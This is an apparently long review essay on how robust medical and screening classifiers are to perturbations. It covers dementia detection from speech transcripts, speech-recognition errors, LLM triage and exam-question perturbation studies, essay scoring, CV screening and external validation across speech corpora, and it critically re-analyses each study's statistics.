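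These drops of 14 and 18 points may reflect memorisation of the original transcripts, in which case they are weak evidence of how the model would handle a new patient's paraphrased words. The same paper reports only 78% for BERT on the ADReSS test set, so the 97% almost certainly comes from transcripts that the model had already seen in training. A model that has partly memorised a transcript will lose that advantage when the wording changes, and BERT's accuracy on the altered versions was about the same as its accuracy on new people.

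These studies therefore do not show whether a classifier trained on original transcripts gives the same answers when the test transcripts are rewritten. It would be easy to find out by training one on the 108 originals, rewriting the 48 test transcripts and counting how many answers change in each direction. A changed answer would not always be an error, because rewriting can remove symptoms of dementia from the text.

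### Speech recognition errors

A clinic is more likely to have automatic transcripts than paraphrased ones. In a 2020 study of transcription errors, Balagopalan and colleagues trained a small neural network on 507 measurements of each recording and its transcript. Replacing manual DementiaBank transcripts with automatic ones reduced accuracy from 80.2% to 75.0%. Sensitivity fell by three percentage points and specificity by six.

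They then added artificial errors to the manual transcripts. Deleting 40% of the words reduced F1 by more than 10%, compared with 6.3% for replacing the same share of words and 2.8% for inserting extra ones. Deletions did the most damage to measures of sentence structure, on which the network relied heavily. More than half of the real software's errors on these recordings were deletions.

A classifier that reads text directly may react differently. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier of this kind on manual transcripts and tested it on automatic ones with a word error rate of 33.9%. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The classifier was correct for 42 of 48 people (88%) on both kinds of transcript.

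Eight of the 48 people nevertheless got a different classification, a flip rate of 17% (Wilson interval 9% to 30%). Seven moved from "healthy" to "dementia" and one moved the other way, so the classifier recognised a net three more patients and wrongly flagged a net three more healthy people. The direction of these changes could still be due to chance (p = 0.07), but it agrees with the results for Novikova's altered transcripts.

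At 5% prevalence, these changes would reduce the positive predictive value from 34% to 19%. A clinic that judged the new transcripts by accuracy on a balanced benchmark would expect no difference.

The developers of the recognition software in this study had adapted it to the Pitt corpus, which gave it an advantage. It got only 14% of the picture keywords wrong, and keywords made up 9% of its errors. Software that misses more keywords could shift the classifier's predictions for more healthy people towards "dementia".

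General-purpose speech recognition software makes more errors on these recordings. Liu, Feng and colleagues (*Beyond Manual Transcripts*, 2025) produced 36 automatically transcribed versions of ADReSS, with word error rates from 26% to 69%. Whisper large-v3, a widely used recogniser, had an error rate of 46% before they fine-tuned it on other DementiaBank recordings and 26% afterwards. They seem to have trained a separate classifier on each version. With BERT embeddings, mean accuracy ranged from 74% to 85%, compared with 82% on manual transcripts.

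Seven of the 36 versions beat the manual transcripts, and Liu and colleagues suggest that recognition errors may provide useful clues. But even the best of the 36 led by less than three points, equivalent to between one and two people. The versions averaged 79%, slightly below the manual result. The version with the fewest recognition errors also scored 79%, so a lower word error rate doesn't guarantee a better classifier.

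The idea is still plausible, because speech recognisers make more mistakes on patients' speech. *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026) tested three current recognisers on German speakers and found more errors for people with mild cognitive impairment than for healthy people, and more still for people with dementia. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) used Whisper to transcribe 83 older Americans reading commands to a voice assistant. The word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for people with dementia than for healthy people. They found no difference for mild impairment, but reading a short command may be too easy to reveal one.

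A classifier trained on automatic transcripts can learn to treat transcription errors as symptoms, which makes it dependent on a particular version of the speech recogniser. Cohn and colleagues found a smaller gap between the groups with the larger of two Whisper models, so an update that improves the transcripts could make the errors less predictive. A clinic should therefore repeat the perturbation test whenever its transcription software changes, and count how many predictions flip in each direction.

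### A test with 33,205 items, and what robustness training gained

Small drops are measurable on a large test set. Ming and colleagues used 33,205 articles to test their classifier, which labels medical papers by study design. Its F1, pooled over all labels, fell 9.5 points, from 0.668 on the original articles to 0.573 under the harshest change, which replaced every disease, drug and similar term and then scrambled some words. The 95% intervals are only about ±0.003 around each score. The drop is similar in size to those that Novikova's test could not distinguish from chance.

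After random scrambling, the classifier also changed 25.4% of its originally correct labels, though the scrambling may have removed the evidence for some of them.

Ming and colleagues then tried two training methods to make the classifier rely less on an article's topic. Masking replaced terms such as disease names with a general marker in half of the training articles. Adversarial training added a second classifier that was trained to predict the topic from the main model's internal representation, while the main model was trained to make those predictions fail.

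| Training | F1, original articles | F1, harshest change | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.668 | 0.573 | 25.4% |
| Masking | 0.668 | 0.601 | 20.6% |
| Adversarial | 0.671 | 0.576 | 25.3% |
| Both | 0.671 | 0.604 | 19.9% |

Masking provided nearly all of the gain in robustness. Using both methods reduced the drop from 9.5 points to 6.7, so about 70% of it remained. Performance on the original articles rose by 0.003, a small but statistically significant gain. But masking every training article instead of half reduced F1 on the originals to 0.661, because the topic sometimes helps to identify the study design. In one example, the model trained with both methods gave less weight to words about pigs and no longer recognised a veterinary trial.

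This risk is greater for dementia transcripts. Masking "stool", "sink" and "biscuits" would make a classifier rely less on the picture's content, but failing to mention that content is one sign of dementia. Robustness training is safer when it varies details that the typist or the software introduced.

*Data Augmentation for Dementia Detection in Spoken Language* tried eight methods of adding altered transcripts to the ADReSS training set. The best, back-translation, raised BERT's test accuracy from 78% to 84%, or about three more people classified correctly, but did not raise its sensitivity. The researchers tested the retrained models only on unaltered transcripts, so the results don't show whether the extra training made them more robust.

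## Perturbation results for prompted language models

A prompted language model is not trained on the 108 ADReSS training transcripts, so it cannot overfit them, but a researcher can still fit the prompt too closely to a benchmark. The researcher chooses the wording of the instruction, the number of worked examples, the answer format and the model. Trying three wordings, three numbers of examples and two answer formats produces 18 classifiers. Picking the best of these on the test cases inflates its score, so the researcher should choose the prompt on the training cases and run only that one on the test cases.

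The model can also change after the test. A fine-tuned BERT model stays the same until someone retrains it, but many prompted models run on a company's servers, and the company can update or withdraw them. A clinic that tested its prompt on one version has no test result for the next.

### Changing the instructions or the case

Some perturbation studies change the instructions given with a case, and others change the case itself. A clinic can choose one wording for its instructions, test it and keep it. It cannot control how patients talk, so a model's sensitivity to irrelevant details in their words is a bigger problem than its sensitivity to the instructions.

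On general benchmarks, the wording of a question can greatly affect a model's performance. Romanou and colleagues found that this effect persists in larger models and in models that reason before they answer. According to Tran's summary of their results, accuracy fell by up to 12%, and a single kind of change reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases. Wording accounted for up to half of the variation in some models' performance, although random variation in the answers can inflate that share.

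The answer format can also affect accuracy. Medical benchmarks usually offer several options, and a model may have learned which ones tend to look right. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers" to test whether high scores reflect reasoning or familiar patterns. Accuracy fell substantially. However, the altered questions may simply be harder, because recognising a correct answer is easier than ruling out all the wrong ones. Giving both versions to a group of doctors would show how much of the drop comes from the added difficulty.

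### Triage decisions compared with physicians'

The most informative clinical study, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), asked five models three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, needed to be seen in person, and needed a test, referral or other resource. The cases came from four collections, including posts to a medical forum on Reddit and exam questions. Ten physicians also supplied 7,356 readings of 2,454 texts, three for nearly every text, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The physicians' majority vote on the original version served as the correct answer.

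GPT-4o altered the text in four ways. Two changed or removed the patient's gender. The other two changed the tone of patients' messages by adding either emphasis, with words like "really", or doubt, with words like "maybe". Each model answered three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

The last column of the table covers only cases where the physicians' majority vote was the same before and after the change. It averages over the four kinds of change.

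| | Accuracy on original cases | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama did about as well as the physicians on the original cases, but Qwen lost far more accuracy than the other two when the text changed. A buyer who compared only the scores on the original cases would miss this weakness.

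The physicians look steady in this table partly because the researchers selected cases on which the physicians had not changed their minds. It is fairer to compare accuracy across all the cases with altered tone. Under the emphatic rewrites, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by about ten points, and the published tables imply that the physicians' accuracy fell by about five. Even the five-point drop probably overstates how much the physicians react to tone. Each physician's reading of an original case counted towards the majority that defined the correct answer, while the readings of the altered version came from physicians whose answers had not counted towards it. Some drop would therefore appear even if the text had not changed.

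Emphasis can also be medically relevant, since a patient who says that the pain is "really" bad may need to be seen sooner. A drop in accuracy therefore reflects model error only if the physicians' answer to the calmer version still applies. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), which also compares models with people on altered patient descriptions, warns that some changes of format may hide or play down clinical information. Restricting the analysis to cases where the physicians' vote stayed the same partly addresses this problem. On those cases, GPT-4o's accuracy in deciding whether the patient should be seen still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the message sounded unsure.

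DeepSeek's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell from 82.8% to 59.6% when the patient's gender was swapped, and to 59.5% when it was removed. Gender is unlikely to matter that much in cases chosen because it should be irrelevant. The widths of the published intervals imply that the baseline figure covers about 490 cases and the figure without gender about 670, so the software may have failed to read many of the baseline answers. DeepSeek still lost 14.2 points in the analysis of matched cases, which should correct for this. As a control, GPT-4o could rewrite each case without changing the patient's gender or the tone, which would separate the effect of those changes from the effect of rewriting.

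The size of the effect also varied between collections. Swapping the gender lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on home management by two points on the Reddit posts but raised it by eight on structured clinical vignettes. Under emphatic rewrites, Qwen lost 14.4 points on the Reddit posts and 19.6 on messages from cancer patients. The cancer set has only 58 cases with physicians' answers, so the difference between Qwen's two drops could easily be due to chance. Still, the average drop across all four collections would be a poor prediction of the drop at any one clinic.

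Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. In an earlier study led by Gourabathina, *The Medium is the Message* (2025), models instead tended to recommend less care after non-clinical changes to patients' messages. The direction of the error apparently depends on the models, the prompt and the changes, so a clinic would have to measure it on its own system.

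### Demographic details added to exam questions

Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs*, tested six models on 150 questions from American medical licensing exams. They put a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before each question, using six combinations of sex and ethnicity, and compared the answers with those to the unaltered question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%).

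Some of those changes would have happened without the added phrase, because the researchers ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers partly random. If a model gives one answer to a question 90% of the time and a second answer 10% of the time, two identical runs will disagree 18% of the time (1 − 0.9² − 0.1²). Real models give the same answer to many questions almost every time, so random variation probably doesn't explain the whole 20.3%. The researchers had ten repeated runs for each question and could have used them to measure how often answers change when the prompt stays the same, but they don't report this.

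The phrases also made some of the questions incoherent. One question was about a 25-year-old woman with double vision. After the change, it began with a 45-year-old white male who "presents with a 25-year-old woman comes to the physician". MedGemma changed its answer for four of the six phrases. This is hard to attribute to demographic bias because the text contradicts itself about the patient's age and sex. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe their method as a stress test.

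The rates for individual models range from 16.0% for MedGemma to 59.3% for OpenBioLLM. They average 36%, so they can't measure the same thing as the overall rate of 20.3%, which covers the same six models. Each individual rate corresponds to a whole number of the 150 questions, so it may be the share of questions where at least one phrase changed the answer. If so, these rates are closer to a worst-case measure than to a flip rate.

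In a second test, each model had to make the smallest realistic change to a case that would make a different answer correct. Only 228 of 900 attempts (25.3%) succeeded. In one success, MedGemma doubled a patient's weight, which doubled the correct dose of heparin. DeepSeek answered 81.6% of the original questions correctly but succeeded at 10.0% of these rewrites. The test measures a different skill from classification, since a model that answers questions well may still write them badly. The researchers also chose as the target the first option that differed from the model's own answer, and for some questions no small change would make that option correct.

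### False claims, confident opinions and everyday language

A prompted model reads the patient's text and its instructions together, so an irrelevant statement in the text can influence the answer. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, compared two changes to the prompt. They either added a false health claim, labelled as unsupported, or replaced medical terms with everyday ones. They tested four small models on 100 items from each of three datasets: questions about biomedical research, medical exam questions, and tweets to be classified by attitude to COVID-19 vaccines.

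| Accuracy over 300 items | Original | With a false claim | In everyday terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 69.7% | 67.3% | 68.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 45.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.0% | 54.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 66.0% | 58.0% | 66.0% |

False claims lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average, while everyday terms lowered it by only 1.4. Zhao and Yang report flip rates of 9% to 38% under false claims, but also a rate of 5% for Llama on one dataset.

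The paper also reports that the confidence intervals before and after the false claims do not overlap, but its table shows this only for Mistral. Checking for overlap is the wrong test here, because each model answered the same 300 items twice. GPT-4.1-Nano changed about 58 answers and ended with 24 fewer correct. Even if every change was between right and wrong, 41 answers would have got worse and 17 better, which gives a p-value below 0.003 in a McNemar test. The evidence is therefore stronger than the overlapping intervals suggest.

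The vaccine tweets account for much of the average drop. Accuracy on them fell by about 12 points, compared with about six on the research questions and 3.5 on the exam questions. The perturbation may have changed the correct label for some tweets. If "Natural immunity is always better than vaccine-induced immunity" is added before a tweet that welcomes a vaccine, a reader could reasonably take the combined text as neutral, but the researchers kept the original label.

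The small effect of everyday terms is only partly reassuring, because the software replaced only individual terms from a fixed vocabulary. Real patients also leave things out and tell events in a confusing order. In one exam question, the software replaced the names of blood tests, which made the question harder to match with its answer options, and two of the four models then got it wrong.

Opinions, like false facts, can sway models. According to *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025), GPT-4o became less accurate when the prompt contained an assertively worded outside opinion. Missing medical history affected Gemini 1.5 Flash more. A dementia classifier could face both problems if its input included a referral letter. For the same patient, one doctor might write "clearly Alzheimer's" and another "some concerns about memory".

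### Irrelevant details in psychiatric risk scores

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, had four models estimate the risk of hospitalisation for 50 invented patients. Each profile began with 15 relevant facts, such as a diagnosis. The researchers then added up to 50 details they considered irrelevant, such as eye colour and favourite season, five at a time. They used four prompts and repeated each request five times, for 44,000 responses in all. They averaged the scores and measured instability as the absolute difference between a patient's average score with the extra details and the average without them.

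They report that the first five details produced the largest shift, and conclude that even a little irrelevant information can make the models unreliable. Randomness alone would produce the same pattern. The starting profile has an instability of zero because it is compared with itself. Any second set of five responses will have a slightly different average, and taking the absolute value makes every difference positive. Instability would therefore jump at the first step and then level off, even if the models ignored the added details. Running the original profile a second time would have shown how large this jump is.

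A steady rise in instability as details accumulate is better evidence, since randomness wouldn't produce one. Panda and colleagues found a significant rise in 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt, or in eight under the stricter threshold they set to allow for multiple tests. GPT-4o mini's instability rose significantly under all four prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose significantly under the neutral prompt but seems to have fallen under a prompt asking for formal, logical reasoning. The abstract's claim of an effect across all models and prompts is too broad.

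In some of the models' explanations, having a driving licence raised the risk score by 0.5 and being bilingual lowered it by 0.5, each with a plausible medical reason. But the logical prompt told the model to give contributions that added up exactly, which encourages it to assign a number to everything on the list. The researchers note that they could not check whether these numbers reflect how the model arrived at its score. Some of the "irrelevant" details, such as relationship status and exercise, may matter in psychiatry.

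The patients are fictional and have no outcomes, so nobody can say whether the extra details made the scores less accurate. The study shows that some models' scores change with the length of the record. A clinic could check for this by adding the same irrelevant sentences to real records and comparing the scores with those from a rerun of the unchanged records.

### Damaged text in mental health tasks

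In *TRUSTMH-BENCH*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six general models and six built for mental health. They altered characters, words and sentences in the text, each at three intensities. The two tasks were identifying the disorder discussed in a text and replying to someone in distress.

All 12 models classified less accurately as the damage increased. Accuracy fell most for Simpsybot, a specialised model, from 50% to 21%. In the reply task, another model graded the responses out of five. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 4.59 to 1.92, the largest drop of any model, while the specialised models' scores declined more gradually.

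Heavily damaged texts may no longer contain the information needed to answer. People reading the same texts would provide a standard of comparison, as the physicians did in the triage study. The results under light damage are more relevant to a clinic, where inputs should usually be legible.

For the benchmark's demographic test, Xiong and colleagues removed signs of identity from conversations, then varied the person's race, gender, age, religion and social class, and compared the quality of the replies. On a five-point scale, scores differed between groups by 0.02 to 0.04 points for GPT-5.1 and by 0.29 for PsycoLLM, one of the models with the largest differences. These gaps are small compared with the effects of damaged text, although an average score could hide a few seriously worse replies.

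### Whether the results apply to current models

Most of the models in these experiments are old. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024, and the public-health study used only small models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are more recent, but their developers have since released stronger ones. The clinical rates above are therefore not reliable estimates for today's best models.

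The older results still matter to many users. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company may run a model with 8 or 32 billion parameters on its own computers, and the triage study suggests that models of that size can differ greatly in stability. People using newer models will find the methods more useful than the results.

### Does accuracy bring robustness?

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues argue that models become robust on a task once they have mastered it, so researchers could spend less effort measuring robustness separately. They ran nine openly available models on 100 examples from each of six benchmarks. They tested each example in 24 versions, combining two prompt wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random characters and two temperatures. They counted a model as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer in all 24.

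The models scored 95% to 97% on film reviews and were fully consistent on 81% to 94% of the examples. If errors had been independent across the versions, the consistency figure would have been 33% to 54%. Consistency was much lower on harder benchmarks. Across all pairs of model and benchmark, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness.

Several of the clinical studies conclude that high accuracy doesn't guarantee stability. The studies tested different things, which explains part of the disagreement.

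| | What changed | Measure of robustness | Models' accuracy on unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | Prompt wording, worked examples, stray characters, temperature | Same answer in all 24 versions | Average of 45% to 97%, depending on the benchmark |
| Gourabathina and colleagues | Gender and tone of the patient description | Loss of accuracy | 74% to 92% |
| Zhao and Yang | A false claim, or everyday terms | Loss of accuracy and flip rate | 58% to 70% |
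| Deb Purkayastha and colleagues | A demographic phrase before the case | Share of changed answers | 55% to 87% |

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used one alternative prompt wording per benchmark and did not reword the examples, so a film review, for instance, changed only by stray characters or altered spacing. Their result therefore concerns the part of the input that a clinic can set in advance. It is weak evidence of how a model would treat two patients with the same illness when one sounds more anxious, and they caution that it may not extend to changes that affect meaning.

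The 92.4% also comes largely from differences between benchmarks. Models are more accurate and more consistent on easy tasks than on hard ones. Someone choosing a model for one task needs to know whether the more accurate model is also more consistent, which is less clear. On a reading comprehension test, two versions of the same model, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, had accuracies within one point of each other, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of the examples and the smaller one on 56%.

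A model can also be consistent because it is always wrong. For further support, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues cite an independent benchmark of questions about tables. On its financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score (0.63) but got 4% of the answers right.

Even so, the clinical evidence against their view is weaker than it looks. Zhao and Yang point to GPT-4.1-Nano, which lost eight points from a starting accuracy of 66%, but a model at 66% hasn't mastered the task. Qwen's 90% in the triage study isn't mastery either, since always giving the more common answer would have scored 84% to 86%. In the study of demographic phrases, the more accurate models changed their answers much less often, with a correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and the rate of changed answers across the six models, even though the researchers treat the two as separate abilities. In the triage study,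 the correlation between initial accuracy and the drop on matched cases was close to zero. Neither correlation is reliable, because each is based on only five or six models.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also argue that perturbations act like arbitrary noise, because no kind of change had much effect on average accuracy. But changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, as they did when Tran swapped confusable words. The direction matters in medicine. Researchers could classify the direction of 68 changes that demographic phrases caused in MedGemma's answers, and in 47 of them the new answer was more aggressive. These changes came from a limited number of questions, so they are not independent, but they suggest something other than random scatter.

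The dispute makes little practical difference for the dementia classifier, because its accuracy of 82% or 83% on ADReSS is well short of mastery and both sides would expect its answers to vary with the input. Even at the higher accuracy reached on film reviews, 6% to 19% of the examples received more than one answer across the 24 versions. At those rates, in a test set of 48 people, the results of three to nine would depend on how someone set up the prompt.

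### Essay marking and job applications

Essay-marking research has much larger datasets than dementia research, so it can help test whether more data would solve the problem. Many studies use a public collection of about 13,000 school essays. Developers usually judge an automatic marker by how closely its scores agree with those of human markers.

Kabra, Bhatia and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation Toolkit for Robustness Testing of Automatic Essay Scoring Systems*, altered essays in ways that should lower the mark. They tested five systems, from older ones based on measured features to neural networks. Adding material unrelated to the question, even enough to change a quarter of an essay, did not lower the scores and on average raised them. These systems would pass many invariance tests but fail this directional test.

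The same kind of system can also react too strongly to small changes. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable and Oversensitive* (2021), Singla, Parekh and colleagues found that adding a few words changed the score of about 95% of the essays. The systems had learned to associate certain words with particular marks and made little use of context, even when built on BERT. Silence provided a similar shortcut in the Pitt recordings. A larger test set from the same source would contain the same association, so the systems would perform well on it too.

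Studies of hiring usually change only the name on a CV. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) did this with more than 500 CVs and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models turned each text into an embedding and ranked CVs by how closely they matched the job. The models significantly favoured names associated with white people in 85.1% of tests and names associated with women in only 11.1%.

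Neither the essay markers nor these CV rankers were prompted chat models, so the rates don't apply to the systems in the triage study. They do help answer the question about data. Measuring a small effect of a name or a stray word takes a large test set, and 48 transcripts are too few. Even a large set won't reveal the effect unless someone makes the change and compares the two results. A screening tool could agree with recruiters on 100,000 CVs and still rank the same person differently under another name, particularly if the recruiters favoured the same names.

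## Testing on data collected elsewhere

A perturbation test covers only the changes a researcher thinks of making, but a new clinic may differ from the benchmark in its patients, microphones, interviewers and speaking task all at once. External validation tests a model on data that other people collected, at another place or by another procedure. Nobody may retrain the model, pick new features or move the threshold after seeing the new data.

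External validation can reveal an unexpected failure, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the fine-tuned BERT model scored 83% on ADReSS and 65% at a clinic in Leeds. The drop could come from British vocabulary, milder patients or poor transcripts. Perturbation tests can separate these explanations, for example by putting British words into the ADReSS transcripts and changing nothing else.

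### Leaving out one corpus at a time

A researcher with several collections of recordings can imitate external validation without gathering new data. In leave-one-corpus-out testing, the researcher trains a model on all the collections except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each has been the test set. As in nested cross-validation, the researcher must choose the features, scaling and threshold using only the training collections.

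Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, tested on data collected elsewhere using four corpora and 663 speakers. They used XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT, for text and wav2vec 2.0 for sound, kept both models frozen, and trained a logistic regression on the embeddings. The two classes were healthy people and people "at risk", which combined Alzheimer's disease, MCI and other impairments.

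| Corpus left out | Language and task | Speakers | AUC, text model | AUC, sound model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCMMSC | Mandarin; picture description, word fluency and conversation | 116 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Pitt | English; Cookie Theft picture | 291 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| TAUKADIAL | Mandarin; connected speech | 169 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Chou | Mandarin; picture description | 87 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Average | | | 0.77 | 0.69 |

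(The text model's 0.85 follows from its published average. The sound model's figures are for its middle layer.)

The text model averaged 0.769 across the four corpora, but it scored only 0.520 on NCMMSC, with an interval from 0.407 to 0.627, which is close to guessing. The good results elsewhere would not benefit a clinic that resembled NCMMSC. The average is also a poor forecast of the score on a fifth corpus. Its standard error would be about 0.10 if the four corpora were a random sample of places.

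Language can't be the main reason for the failure, because NCMMSC is in Mandarin and, according to the paper, two of the model's three training corpora are too. The mixture of tasks is a more plausible explanation, and testing the picture descriptions in NCMMSC separately would help to check it. The corpus may also be hard for any model. Lu and colleagues don't report how well a model does when its training and test speakers both come from NCMMSC, which would help to settle this.

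Merging mild impairment with Alzheimer's disease probably explains some of the variation, because "at risk" describes different people in different corpora. But Chou was the easiest corpus, and it should have been one of the hardest, because its patients have only mild, memory-related impairment, which is normally harder to detect than Alzheimer's disease.

### Whether the four corpora are separate

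The scores on Chou and TAUKADIAL are suspiciously high. The best AUC for separating MCI from normal cognition was 0.744 even with the long Framingham recordings, and the sound model was almost perfect on Chou but at chance on NCMMSC and Pitt.

TAUKADIAL has also been difficult for other researchers. In *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained and tested more than 25 models on TAUKADIAL, and the best got 64% of the recordings right. An AUC of 0.85 usually goes with an accuracy of about 77%. It would be odd for a model trained on other corpora to beat models trained on TAUKADIAL by so much.

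If the two corpora share speakers, that would explain all of this. Both have exactly three recordings per speaker. Lu and colleagues added the corpus name to each speaker's ID, so a person who appeared in both would have counted as two people, one in the training data and one in the test data. If all 87 Chou speakers were also among the 169 in TAUKADIAL, the training data would have included every speaker in the Chou test and about half of those in the TAUKADIAL test, which fits the order of the scores.

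The evidence that the two corpora share speakers is circumstantial. They might instead have different speakers but share a hospital and a microphone, in which case a shortcut learned on one could also work on the other. Comparing the sound files would show whether they share speakers. If they do, only the results for NCMMSC and Pitt are external, and the text model's AUC on those two averages 0.63.

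Lu and colleagues describe the part of TAUKADIAL they used as Mandarin and count 507 recordings in it, but Dong and colleagues count only 508 in the whole dataset, which includes both English and Mandarin. The "Mandarin" part therefore probably includes the English speakers. If so, the 0.74 on Pitt is weaker evidence that a model can transfer from Mandarin to English, because the training data already contained some English.

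### Speech markers that change direction

Lu and colleagues also examined 70 interpretable markers, such as the share of silence, the speech rate and the ratio of pronouns. For each marker in each corpus, they calculated the difference between the averages for at-risk and healthy speakers, in standard deviations. For 59 of the 70 markers, the difference was positive in at least one corpus and negative in another.

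Markers with no relation to the disease would produce almost the same number of conflicts. If each direction were a coin toss, all four would agree one time in eight (2 × (1/2)⁴), and about 61 of the 70 markers would show a conflict. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the differences. In a corpus of 87 speakers, a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations would come out in the wrong direction about one time in six. A more informative count would include only markers that are clearly higher in patients in one corpus and clearly lower in another.

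Individual markers are easier to interpret. The share of silence was lower for at-risk speakers in NCMMSC and higher in the other three corpora. At-risk speakers talked faster than healthy ones in NCMMSC and Pitt, but slower in TAUKADIAL and Chou. Pauses depend heavily on the task and on how software divides a recording, so these reversals are plausible. Pronoun ratios were higher for at-risk speakers in all four corpora. That alone could be chance, since about nine of the 70 markers would agree in all four corpora if their directions were random. But Phelps and colleagues found the same difference in ADReSS.

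With all 70 markers, the classifier's average AUC was 0.538, and on one corpus it was as low as 0.395. A model with only four markers did better, at 0.629 on average and 0.588 on the worst corpus. Lu and colleagues chose the four markers that best separated the groups on average across the training corpora. Choosing four by p-value instead gave an average AUC of 0.506. The pronoun ratio was chosen in all four rounds and the share of silence in three, although the paper lists silence among the least reliable markers.

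### Combining the text model with selected markers

Next, Lu and colleagues combined the four-marker model with the text model:

combined score = α × marker score + (1 − α) × text score

With equal weights (α = 0.5), the average AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.785. With three quarters of the weight on the markers (α = 0.75), the AUC on NCMMSC rose from 0.520 to 0.615. These gains come from two different classifiers, and a clinic would have to choose between them without knowing which of the four corpora its data resembled.

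The gain on NCMMSC was 0.095, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.195. Lu and colleagues treat this as confirmation, but the interval just includes zero. The result, from 116 speakers, is promising but needs repeating on another difficult corpus. The markers may also contribute less than they seem to, because a model given only the length of each recording and transcript had an average AUC of 0.580, not far below the 0.629 from the four markers.

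GroupDRO, a standard technique used for comparison, gives extra weight during training to whichever corpus the model currently handles worst. It had an average AUC of 0.766 but scored 0.504 on NCMMSC, so doing well on every training corpus did not ensure that it would do well on a new one.

All these results are AUCs, which measure only how well a model ranks people within a corpus. A model might rank patients at a new clinic perfectly and still flag nearly all of them if their scores are all higher than those in the training data. An external validation should therefore also report sensitivity and specificity at the threshold chosen beforehand.

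### Training on cleaned and uncleaned recordings

Sun and colleagues used external validation to test whether noise removal helps. DementiaBank distributes the 552 Pitt recordings of the Cookie Theft task in original and cleaned versions. ADReSS and ADReSSo contain cleaned recordings. ADReSS-M contains the same 237 English recordings as ADReSSo, but without the cleaning.

The external test set was the Lu corpus (unrelated to Lu and colleagues), which contains 56 uncleaned descriptions of the same picture, 27 of them by patients. The main classifier used a frozen speech model with a small trainable part on top, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Training on the original Pitt recordings gave the best average F1 on the Lu corpus, 0.745. Training on cleaned recordings usually gave higher scores within the same dataset but lower ones on the Lu corpus. ADReSSo,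 a partial exception, transferred fairly well with the main classifier but not consistently with two others.

Some of this could be due to the amount of training data, because Pitt has more than three times as many recordings as ADReSS. Sun and colleagues avoided that problem in a second experiment by cleaning the original Pitt recordings themselves with five different programs and training a classifier on each version. Cleaning the Lu recordings with the same program used on the training data always improved the result, so part of the loss came from a mismatch between training and test audio. But none of these classifiers did as well as the one trained and tested on uncleaned recordings.

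The margins of error are wide. An F1 of 0.745 corresponds to about 42 of the 56 recordings classified correctly, with a 95% Wilson interval from 62% to 84%. The paper tests whether each classifier does better than a baseline that always gives the more common answer, but not whether one classifier does better than another.

Results from a prompted model are clearer evidence that cleaning matters. Sun and colleagues gave the recordings to Kimi-Audio, a language model that accepts sound, and asked for a one-word diagnosis, with no worked examples in the prompt. The counts below are reconstructed from its F1 scores on two versions of the same 237 recordings.

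| | Called "dementia" | Patients correct (of 122) | Healthy people correct (of 115) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned (ADReSS-M) | 107 | 79 | 87 | 70% |
| Cleaned (ADReSSo) | 175 | 108 | 48 | 66% |

Accuracy fell by only four points, but specificity dropped from 76% to 42% and at least 68 people got a different answer. The speakers and their words are the same in both versions, so this comparison is a perturbation test, and it shows that the processing changed the answers.

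### How a recording can contain a shortcut and still transfer better

These results seem to conflict with the silence experiment, in which a network could identify patients from the background noise in the original Pitt recordings. A classifier trained on recordings with such a strong shortcut should fail on data collected elsewhere.

Both findings can be true. A shortcut raises the score within Pitt, but a classifier can also learn from the real speech in the recordings. Its score on the Lu corpus depends only on what carries over from Pitt. Cleaning removes most of the shortcut, but it also distorts the speech and makes the training audio less like the uncleaned test audio.

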